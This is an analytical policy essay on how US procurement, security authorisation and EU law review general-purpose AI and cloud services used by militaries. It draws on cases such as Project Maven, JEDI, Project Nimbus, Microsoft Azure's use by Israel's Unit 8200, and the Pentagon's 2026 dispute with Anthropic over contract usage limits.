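The review of a cloud purchase starts with the information the customer will store. The main civilian review programme is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which began in 2011 so that agencies could reuse each other's security checks.

Officials first rate the harm that would follow from three kinds of failure: somebody reads the information without permission (a loss of confidentiality), somebody changes or destroys it improperly (integrity), or users can't reach it when they need it (availability). Each gets a rating of low, moderate or high, and the highest of the three sets the level for the whole system:

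level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

A payroll service might score moderate, moderate and low, which makes it moderate overall. The overall level determines how many safeguards the supplier needs. The traditional process requires about 150 at the low level and more than 400 at the high level, covering areas such as passwords, encryption, staff vetting and backups. The supplier documents the safeguards, an independent assessor tests them, and an official accepts the remaining risk by signing an authorisation. Monitoring continues afterwards. Since 2025 FedRAMP has been moving to a faster system, 20x, that relies more on automated evidence.

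The Defense Department adds its own impact levels. Level 2 is for public and other non-sensitive information, level 4 for controlled but unclassified information, level 5 for more sensitive unclassified material, and level 6 for information classified up to secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency gives a cloud service a provisional authorisation, and the official responsible for each system then decides whether to use the service. Palantir offered Claude at level 6.

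This scrutiny is serious, and some of it concerns safety. Under the federal standard, a high rating covers security failures that could kill people, so a cloud service for targeting should get tougher treatment than one for payroll. But reviewers are required to assess only what would happen if security failed, not what the system could do if it stayed secure and worked as designed.

The outdated record on the school at Minab shows that data can be secure and still wrong. As far as is known, nobody hacked the record or changed it improperly, and authorised staff could read it on the day, so it had kept its confidentiality, integrity and availability in the security sense. A foundation model can likewise go through security authorisation without anybody measuring how often it misreads an intelligence report, because the authorisation covers the service that runs the model.

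| Review | Trigger | Main question | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | An autonomous weapon with no exemption | Will it attack only what the commander intended? | Software that only suggests targets; the number of extra strikes |
| Legal review of weapons | A new or modified weapon | Could its use be unlawful? | Tools that are not weapons; errors in a particular target file |
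| FedRAMP and impact levels | Government information in a cloud | Could somebody steal, alter or block it? | Wrong answers from a secure system; what customers do with the answers |

The June memorandum could narrow the gap for models. It directs national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and the definition of the "AI technology stack" ranges from chips and cloud services to applications. Agencies had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI across national security work. Such tests would apply to a language model even if it was not considered a weapon.

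Other parts of the memorandum point the opposite way. Trump told agencies to update procurement so that they can bring in the most advanced models quickly, and to make sure no company can disable or change a system that troops depend on. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. A framework accompanying Biden's memorandum had required agencies to list and assess "high-impact" uses, which was the closest thing the national security agencies had to a safety review that applied whether or not weapons were involved. Trump ordered a replacement policy within 90 days that should match the civilian rules as closely as is "appropriate", which leaves agencies a great deal of discretion.

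### When the contract supplies the rules

If no general rule covers how the armed forces use a model, the contract may be the only place to put one. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, calls this "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). She argues that deals between the government and single companies increasingly settle questions that belong in statutes. Unlike a statute, which legislators debate in public and which applies to everybody, a contract binds only those who signed it. What a supplier can enforce depends on the kind of contract.

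Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook of standard clauses. If the government and the supplier disagree, the supplier usually has to keep working and pursue a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. Compensation is normally money and can arrive months or years later. A company that thinks the military is misusing its model therefore has no quick way to stop the misuse.

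Other-transaction agreements aren't governed by those rules. Congress created them for research and prototypes, partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government work. The Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to them, and the parties negotiate their own termination rights, dispute procedures and limits on use. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was a two-year agreement of this type, worth up to $200 million.

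Resale adds more contracts. Palantir, for example, is an integrator, a company that combines other firms' products, in its case including Claude, into one system. A model developer's contract with an integrator might forbid using the model to choose targets. The integrator might then build targeting software and sell it to an army under a second contract that has no such limit. If officers used the model to choose targets, the army would not have breached any contract. The integrator may have, and the developer could complain to it or cut it off. An auditor who read only one of the contracts would not see a problem.

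Tillipman notes that a supplier's most effective safeguard may be technical, since software that blocks a request works immediately. The Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" puts that safeguard in doubt too. Ending the contract is a poor substitute, because by then the use the supplier objected to has already happened.

Her criticism is strong on enforcement, but it can give ordinary contracts too much credit. The federal contracting rules were written to govern price, competition and disputes, so a standard contract can comply fully without limiting targeting at all. A carefully negotiated other-transaction agreement could contain several such limits. Still, the flexibility of these agreements makes outcomes depend on bargaining power, and secrecy makes those outcomes hard for outsiders to check.

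Weapons rules don't depend on the contract in this way. Directive 3000.09 requires testing "regardless of acquisition pathway", and counts a weapon as fielded once it is in operational use, even if the Pentagon bought it as a prototype. Security authorisation also comes from general law on federal information systems, and applies to a cloud service under any kind of deal. The safeguards that vary from contract to contract are those on what a model may do, which no general review supplies.

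### Civilian agencies and the inventory problem

A broader range of AI uses triggers safety review at civilian agencies. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-21 on how agencies use AI. It was still the reference point for civilian policy in June 2026, when Trump's memorandum cited it. The memo classifies a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train staff, maintain human oversight and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The memo does not cover national security systems.

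Suppose a housing agency buys a chatbot for 5,000 staff. Most of them use it to draft emails, which requires no assessment. Then one office starts asking the chatbot to rank applications for emergency housing, and its clerks generally follow the ranking. That use is high-impact and requires the full set of safeguards. But the agency has signed no new contract and paid nothing extra, so the rule depends on somebody noticing the new use.

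Agencies are supposed to notice AI uses that need a safety review through the public inventories that a 2022 law requires. But the law's definition of an AI system excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor or map navigation system. Under the budget office's reporting instructions, agencies have also been able to record routine uses of commercial AI, such as summarising a document, in a short standard list instead of describing each one. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory of individual uses.

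These exceptions make sense because an inventory with an entry for every spell-checker would bury the systems that decide who gets a benefit. But they also make a general product hard to see just when it is easiest to put to a new use. The complaint about infrastructure is largely right on this point, though the explanation is that the drafters classed some software as ordinary, not that they were influenced by fear. Ordinary software can be put to a different use while keeping the same name.

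Civilian contracts may also come to resemble military ones. Tillipman reports that in early 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. A civilian agency would then have to rely more on its own assessment of each use.

### The European Union's change of mind

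The European Commission's original draft of the EU AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI almost entirely by use. It banned a few practices and placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, identified mainly by their intended purpose. The list included scoring exams, sorting job applications, judging creditworthiness and helping the police assess evidence. A model with no particular purpose wasn't on the list. If another company built it into an exam-scoring product, that company would have most of the duties.

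Governments and companies fought over this gap for more than two years. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, proposed wording that would have kept general-purpose systems out of the law unless someone gave them a purpose the law covered. France, the next chair, proposed duties for those systems in May 2022. Time magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk, and quoted a 2022 paper in which the company argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory described similar efforts by Google and Microsoft, which wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that put models to risky uses.

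The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for separate duties on foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead, while France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were trying to compete with American developers. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the law took effect in August 2024.

The final law has two layers. The first keeps separate duties for high-risk uses. The second requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The most capable models, which the law identifies partly by the compute used to train them, count as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must also evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. These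 duties apply before anybody knows what a customer will do, so they are closer to a trigger based on capability than any American rule is. Cloud hosts and chipmakers have hardly any duties under the law.

In the EU, duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The main duties for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In 2026, negotiators for Parliament and the member states accepted new dates of December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the EU is enforcing rules on one type of infrastructure well before its rules on exam scoring and hiring, the opposite of what the complaint suggests.

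The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. A company that sells one model to European banks and to an army still has the Act's general duties for that model, because it sells the model on the civilian market. The army can therefore benefit indirectly from some civilian scrutiny, but its targeting system, built on the same model, is exempt, so the Act doesn't require anyone to check it.

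### Are these triggers about vividness?

How frightening a system is to imagine does not explain which systems the rules cover. The EU AI Act classifies exam-scoring software as high-risk but excludes autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines, even though the way they kill people is easy to picture, and its central test is whether a person selects the target. The Defense Department issued the directive five months before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched, so the campaign can't have prompted it. Bondar and Mande could be right that readers picture a drone, but that is a claim about how people apply the definition, and the definition itself does not depend on a weapon's shape.

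Closeness to the harm fits the American rules much better. The strictest review applies to machines that make the final decision, and the duties are weaker when a person comes between the machine and the victim.

Tying safety reviews to specific uses mostly makes sense, because harm depends heavily on use and a tester needs a use to test against. One of the Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive repeats, calls for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within them. An examiner can check whether a gun recognises a tank in fog, but not whether a cloud account is safe in general. A full review of every account would mostly cover routine uses such as payroll.

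The logic of these reviews depends on two assumptions that fit general-purpose products badly. The first is that somebody knows the product's use at the time of the review, but the most important use of a cloud contract may emerge years after signing. The second is that a person who approves each result will catch enough errors, however many results there are. Both assumptions come from rules designed for products that arrive finished, and an official could follow every rule correctly without ever reviewing the system as a whole.

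A change of use would be a better trigger for reviewing infrastructure than the signing of a contract, because at signing even a weapons-style review may have nothing specific to examine. The directive already has such a trigger for autonomous weapons, which can need approval again if they get new algorithms, a new mission or new kinds of target. Maven has long outgrown its original task and, according to Bondar and Mande, became a formal programme of record in March 2026. If the Pentagon had classed it as an autonomous weapon, some of the changes to it could have sent it back to the senior reviewers.

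## Cloud contracts, from Project Maven to Azure in Israel

When no law requires a safety review of a product, the people who make it sometimes object to its sale. Google employees objected in 2018 to an early part of Project Maven, and staff at Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub have since protested against other government contracts. These contracts differ greatly in price, purpose and customer, so comparing them helps show what makes people object to a general-purpose product.

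### Drone footage at Google

In September 2017 Google became a subcontractor on Maven, supplying software to detect and track vehicles and other objects in drone video. Bergen (2018), in *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals*, puts the contract's value at $9 million, but internal emails showed that cloud executives expected it to bring in more than $250 million. Tech Brew (2022) gives $250 million as a possible annual figure, so the executives may have hoped for a larger total.

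About 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, by April 2018, and more than 4,000 had signed by June. At least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. The signers replied that the military could easily use it to assist with those tasks once it was delivered. They wanted Google to stay out of "the business of war", and warned that the contract would damage the company's brand and its ability to recruit. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reprints the letter.

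The signers asked Google to cancel the work rather than test it, and they didn't ask how often the software would mistake a family's car for a fighter's. Their only response to the argument that other companies would do the work anyway was that this made the contract no less risky for Google.

On 1 June 2018 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract, which expired in March 2019. Google also adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025. Palantir took over the Maven work, so the protest had little effect on what the Pentagon could do.

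Some of Google's staff distinguished between infrastructure and applications. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, supported selling the military services such as Gmail but had reservations about AI for autonomous weapons. Peter Asaro, an academic who organised a letter supporting the protesters, told Bergen that the distinction was hard to maintain because so many cloud services already contained AI. Bergen expected executives seeking more defence contracts to talk about storage and email and avoid mentioning AI.

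### JEDI and its successor

The next big contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), was more than a thousand times as large. The Pentagon planned to pay one supplier up to $10 billion over ten years for cloud services that could hold classified data. Officials were open about its military purpose. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, predicted that it would "revolutionize how we fight and win wars", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*. Officials also expected to build new military systems on it, so JEDI had much broader exposure to advanced weapons than Maven.

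Google withdrew in October 2018 and gave two reasons. It "couldn't be assured" that the contract would fit its new AI principles, and parts of the work required government certifications it didn't have. Firstpost reported that Google had provisional approval to handle data at the "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances.

It is hard to tell how much the principles mattered. Bergen had called Google a long shot for the contract even before the Maven protest. Google also said it would have bid for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. This suggests that Google didn't object to all military work, although it might have picked portions that suited its principles. The protest probably made withdrawal easier, but Google might well have lost or stayed out even without the protest.

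An anonymous group of Microsoft employees urged the company not to bid on JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract* quotes their letter, which said they had not joined Microsoft "with the intent of ending lives and enhancing lethality". Nobody outside the group knows how many people signed it. They also quoted a Pentagon official who had said JEDI was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department", according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. The employees were judging a cloud contract by what the buyer said it would add to its capability. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in 2019.

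Rival companies fought JEDI for longer and with more success. IBM, Microsoft and Oracle complained that a contract for one supplier favoured Amazon, which already ran the CIA's main cloud. After Microsoft won, Amazon went to court, alleging that it had lost for political reasons, as Good Morning America reported. In July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract after what Nix and Capaccio (2021) described as years of wrangling with the companies. A company that wants a contract has little reason to argue that nobody should have it, so this large and expensive dispute produced almost no safety scrutiny. The Pentagon still wanted cloud services. In its cancellation notice, reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DoD cancels JEDI Cloud contract*, it linked that need to a programme for connecting command and control across the armed forces and another for speeding up its use of AI.

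JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), was worth up to $9 billion. In December 2022 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all won a share, which left no major bidder with a reason to sue.

JWCC drew some protest. TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling feathers internally* reported that more than 1,000 Google employees backed a question, to be put at a company meeting, about whether Google was bidding and how JWCC differed from JEDI. Thomas Kurian, Greene's successor, replied that Google would be "proud" to work with the Pentagon. TechSpot's *Google wants in on the Pentagon's new cloud contract* reported that the Alphabet Workers Union criticised the bid, and the campaign group Win Without War started a petition. But there is no known staff letter on the scale of the Maven one. One likely reason is that opponents had nothing as specific as drone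 footage to object to. Fortune (2021) noted that nobody could tell whether the work would breach Google's principles, because Google's part in it was still unclear.

### Project Nimbus and immigration enforcement

Employees have also objected to products without an obvious lethal use, such as the cloud services in Project Nimbus. Google and Amazon signed this $1.2 billion contract with the Israeli government, including its military, in May 2021, the month of an 11-day war in Gaza. Later that year, more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 Amazon employees signed an open letter against it. They wrote that the technology would make discrimination against Palestinians and their displacement "even crueler and deadlier", according to The Media Line's *Google, Amazon Employees Call to Cancel Project Nimbus Contract With Israel*. They stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

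The contract was months old, and as far as is known, nobody had yet linked it to a particular strike or database. The signers objected to what the customer had done before and what it might do with more computing power.

Google has said that Nimbus isn't meant for secret or very sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. Yet KQED pointed out that the Israeli government names its defence ministry and armed forces among the bodies that lead the project. Both statements could be true if the army uses Nimbus only for routine work, but outsiders can't check whether it does. The terms also limit what the suppliers could do about misuse. According to the organisers quoted in Tech Workers Coalition's *Workers Against Project Nimbus Calling to Community* (2022), neither company may refuse service to a particular Israeli government or military body.

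Staff and outside supporters protested at the companies' offices in September 2022. In April 2024 Google dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins, and the contract continued.

Protests over US immigration enforcement are a cleaner test, because in one case the news changed while the product and the customer stayed the same. In January 2018 Microsoft advertised on its blog that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) would be able to use its government cloud for tasks such as facial recognition. The post drew little reaction. In June, while US officials were separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, people noticed the post, and more than 100 Microsoft employees signed a letter against the company's $19.4 million contract with ICE. Microsoft replied that the work involved email, calendars and documents and had nothing to do with the separations, and it kept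 the contract.

In October 2019, employees of GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary whose software stores code and tracks changes to it, called on the company to cancel its own contract with ICE. They too asked to remain anonymous, according to Fortune (2019). GitHub's chief executive valued the sale at less than $200,000 and said the company could not see what ICE did with the software. Storing code is far removed from arresting people, so closeness to the harm doesn't explain this protest.

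| Contract | Value | Objectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google | $9 million, with hopes of more than $250 million | More than 4,000 signatures | Google let it expire |
| JEDI | Up to $10 billion | Unknown number of Microsoft staff | Google withdrew; the Pentagon later cancelled Microsoft's award |
| JWCC | Up to $9 billion | More than 1,000 Google staff backed a question | Four companies won shares |
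| Project Nimbus | $1.2 billion | More than 390 signatures at two companies | Continued |
| Microsoft cloud for ICE | $19.4 million | More than 100 signatures at first | Continued |
| GitHub for ICE | Less than $200,000 | Anonymous staff letter | Continued |

The Maven letter drew about 440 signatures per million dollars of contract value, compared with about 0.3 for the first Nimbus letter. But Maven's figure falls to 16 if the contract is valued at the $250 million that executives hoped for.

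Neither column measures how dangerous a contract is. A contract's price pays for payroll records as well as targeting, and JEDI, the most expensive in the table, delivered nothing because the Pentagon cancelled it. Google's $9 million contract paid for early work on Project Maven, which now has more than 100,000 military users.

How many employees sign a protest letter depends on whether they know about the contract, feel safe signing and expect to win. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said that Google afterwards closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining power. A letter against Google's 2026 Pentagon deal attracted about 1,000 signatures, a quarter of the Maven total, and one researcher said many colleagues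 didn't know the deal existed. A small number of signatures can therefore mean that a product is harmless, that employees are afraid to sign or that they don't know about the contract.

### How reporters traced the Israeli military's use of Azure

The Israeli military's use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, is the best-documented case of an army relying on an ordinary commercial cloud in wartime. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid was already protesting at Microsoft's developer conference in May 2024, nine months before detailed figures of this use appeared.

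In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation that drew on internal company data, by Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*. They reported three increases:

- In March 2024 the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI was nearly 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.
- The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.
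- Its use of Microsoft's servers rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

Later coverage mostly repeated the 200-fold increase, which is the hardest figure to interpret because the article doesn't give the starting amount. The increase could, for example, be from 10 machine translations a day to 2,000, or from 10,000 to 2 million. The figure also reflects a spike in March 2024. It is good evidence that the military found the tools useful, but we can't tell from it how many strikes they contributed to.

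An Israeli intelligence officer said the military used Azure to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance, and could check the results against its own targeting systems. He used it to search long texts for particular conversations. Azure could also find conversations in which people gave each other directions, and the military's systems could use these to work out locations. Another officer had seen targeting mistakes caused by wrong translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military said that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, and that AI made its intelligence work more accurate.

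In May, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. It said that, after an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm, it had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used these services to target or harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August the Guardian published a more specific allegation, from a joint investigation with two Israeli-Palestinian outlets. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* also reports the findings. Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the US National Security Agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure that Microsoft had customised for it. The unit's own servers had held the calls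 of tens of thousands of suspects. Azure let it keep the calls of millions of people, and its goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

This is unusually direct evidence of what a cloud service adds, because it covers the same unit with and without Azure. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, while several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by helping prevent attacks. Whether the unit needed a commercial cloud is less clear. According to +972 Magazine, the unit's commander turned to Microsoft because military servers alone couldn't hold so much data, but one source thought buying more servers would have been much cheaper.

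The leaked documents suggested that by July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The audio figure only illustrates the amount of data, and it was unclear how much of that data belonged to Unit 8200. The Turkish newspaper Milliyet nevertheless reported that Microsoft had stored 200 million hours of Palestinians' voices. OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, includes Milliyet's headline. The database classed the case as an incident because the reported use had harmed people, although Azure itself was the same as it had been the day before the article.

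### What Microsoft could and could not see

Microsoft opened another review on 15 August and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in a published message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that the company had "ceased and disabled" some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry.

The reviewers could see Microsoft's financial records, emails and internal documents, which showed how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and that it used AI services. The reviewers did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. Microsoft also cannot see software that customers run on their own machines, or the Israeli government's clouds at other companies. Its public statements don't make clear whether it was technically able to read the ministry's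 files, which would depend partly on who held the encryption keys.

These limits affect how much Microsoft's statement in May was worth. Suppose somebody starts out thinking that misuse is as likely as not. If a review detects misuse with probability *d* when it exists, and never raises a false alarm, the probability of misuse after a clean result is:

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

When a review finds nothing, the probability falls from 50 per cent to 9 per cent if the review would catch nine cases in ten, but only to 44 per cent if it would catch one in five. A reviewer who can't look at the files, the customer's own machines or rival clouds would probably catch closer to one case in five.

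Microsoft found the September evidence in its own records, and the reviewers in May had also read documents and interviewed dozens of employees. The main difference seems to be that in August the Guardian told Microsoft where to look. Microsoft said the newspaper had raised "additional and precise allegations", and Smith thanked it because its sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. Microsoft confirmed only "elements" of the story, and it cut off the services without establishing that the files were phone calls or that officers had used them to plan strikes.

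Some Microsoft employees may have known more than headquarters did. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians, and that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended only ten minutes of a 2021 meeting with the unit's commander. But an intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary had heard enough to guess, since the unit was running out of space for its audio files. The Israeli newspaper Globes later reported that Microsoft had investigated whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026).

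The Israeli military denied the central claim, telling +972 Magazine after publication that Microsoft was not helping it store or process data and had not done so in the past. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's finding that the defence ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands.

### After the cut-off

Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings by the time Microsoft disabled the services, seven weeks after the August article appeared. The Guardian reported that the unit appeared to have moved them out of the country within days of the article, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. CBS News noted that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to the Guardian's questions. Nobody seems to have confirmed publicly where the data ended up.

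If the transfer went ahead, Unit 8200 lost little beyond the cost and trouble of moving. But the cut-off also covered AI services, which the unit would have had to replace separately, and it showed other customers that Microsoft might enforce its terms. Semafor called the decision extraordinary, given Microsoft's decades of work with the Israeli military.

In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the restrictions were also complicating a US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attack, because he had challenged the authentication of six recordings. The report is thin, but the problem is plausible because a cloud service that stores surveillance can also store evidence.

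The protests continued, and Microsoft fired four employees after demonstrators occupied Smith's office in August 2025, according to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*. In December, shareholders rejected a proposal for the company to assess how well its human rights checks worked (The National, 2026). In May 2026, Globes reported that the head of Microsoft Israel was leaving after the internal investigation and that several managers responsible for governance had also left.

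The company published its final account in June 2026, in Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and nobody had looked at the ministry's files. Microsoft promised changes in five areas:

- stronger human rights checks before it signs contracts related to national security
- a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
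- regular reviews of its policies when the scope of a project or political circumstances change
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use
- new ways for employees to raise concerns, anonymously if they wish.

The third change comes close to treating a new use of an existing contract as a reason to review it again. American procurement rules don't do this for cloud services. The checks before signing would probably have caught less. Microsoft says Unit 8200 first approached it to discuss cybersecurity, and a reviewer who accepted that purpose in 2021 might have approved the work.

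Microsoft still sells software, cloud and AI services to the ministry. Globes reported that the ministry wanted to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, after moving much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google. Those two companies built data centres in Israel for Nimbus, partly to keep government data out of reach of foreign regulators. The organisers say the companies can't refuse service to a particular unit. The scrutiny of Microsoft may therefore have helped move military data to suppliers with less power to object. In August 2026 organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its remaining ties, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

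### Technology, customer or documented use?

The technology explains part of the difference in how Google's staff reacted to Maven and JWCC. The customer was the same, but staff revolted en masse over Maven, a narrow product with a stated use on drone footage, while the broader JWCC drew a question at a meeting. The comparison isn't perfect, because staff had less leverage by 2021 and several of the strongest opponents had left.

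Protest in general seems to depend most on who the customer is. Nimbus and JWCC are both broad cloud contracts, and Nimbus led to years of demonstrations even though it is much smaller. Employees at Microsoft and GitHub objected to selling email and code storage to ICE, though hardly anyone would mind selling them to a bank. The customer's actions at the time also mattered, as the reaction to Microsoft's old blog post shows. In these cases, images of separated families and bombed neighbourhoods moved people, who didn't need to see images of the servers or software.

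Documented use had more effect on management than protest did. Microsoft kept its Israeli contracts through more than a year of protest and changed course only after reporters named a unit, a country and a type of data that its own terms prohibited. Other pressure had been growing, including a demand from 60 investors in July, so the reporting may not have been enough by itself. But Microsoft disabled only specified services and kept the rest of the relationship, whereas a response to general pressure would more likely have been broader.

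Employees were also among the main sources of information, so it is hard to separate organised interests from what outsiders can find out. The Guardian's story depended on people at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence who were willing to talk. Amazon and Google have had no comparable leak about Unit 8200's recordings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote to both companies about their work for Israel and reported that neither had given a substantive answer.

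One early warning came from the buyer's side. In 2022 lawyers at Israel's Justice Ministry, worried about losing cloud services, noted that France and Germany required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and warned that courts there could order cloud suppliers to restrict their services to Israel. Outsiders learned of the warning in August 2025, about three years after Unit 8200 began storing the calls.

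## Military contracts for foundation models

Microsoft's terms of use gave it grounds to cut off some of the Israeli military's cloud services. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to remove suppliers' restrictions from its contracts for foundation models. Anthropic refused to give up two of its restrictions, and the dispute kept a general-purpose product on front pages for weeks. The dispute centred on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, although the military was reportedly using Claude to help choose targets.

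### What the Pentagon bought

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) expected the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The office's chief listed warfighting, intelligence and business systems as areas of use. The office also said that staff could already use models inside military platforms, including Maven.

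The announcement disclosed that the makers of popular chatbots would be working on warfighting. DefenseScoop reported in August that experts were worried about transparency and unforeseen risks. But the awards are not known to have provoked a staff revolt like the one over Project Maven in 2018.

More detail came out in September 2026, after a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. The four companies had agreed to provide:

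- prototypes of AI tools for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting"
- briefings on how their models performed and what future models might do, in exchange for military test data and briefings on missions, threats and plans
- training, seminars and simulated crises for military staff, with Google also due to report on how adversaries use AI
- "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers that the next generation of models might bring.

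All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI later announced. The phrase is weak evidence for that, since a self-driving supply truck is also an autonomous system. Later versions of the contracts added more products, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

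The Pentagon bought the risk forecasts, a form of safety scrutiny, from the companies it was supposed to scrutinise. Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, called this a conflict of interest. Her objection is reasonable, because a developer that predicts serious danger from its next model gives the customer a reason not to buy it. But developers know their unreleased models best, so the forecasts could still be useful if the Pentagon had independent experts check them.

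### Two limits Anthropic would not drop

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, an office portal the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to offer commercial models for unclassified work to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. That autumn, officials had started to discuss adding Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

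Anthropic's terms for military customers already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, extended the demand to every supplier. His AI strategy memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services. Tillipman points out that Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. That phrase could cover a model's built-in safeguards as well as contract terms.

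Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He told officials that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Researchers could in principle test that claim for a particular weapon. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. That argument challenges the "any lawful use" standard itself, since a use can be lawful merely because legislators never thought of it.

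The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, recalled a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is what they proposed, his objection was serious, since an officer facing a missile attack can't wait for a company's approval. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the two restrictions.

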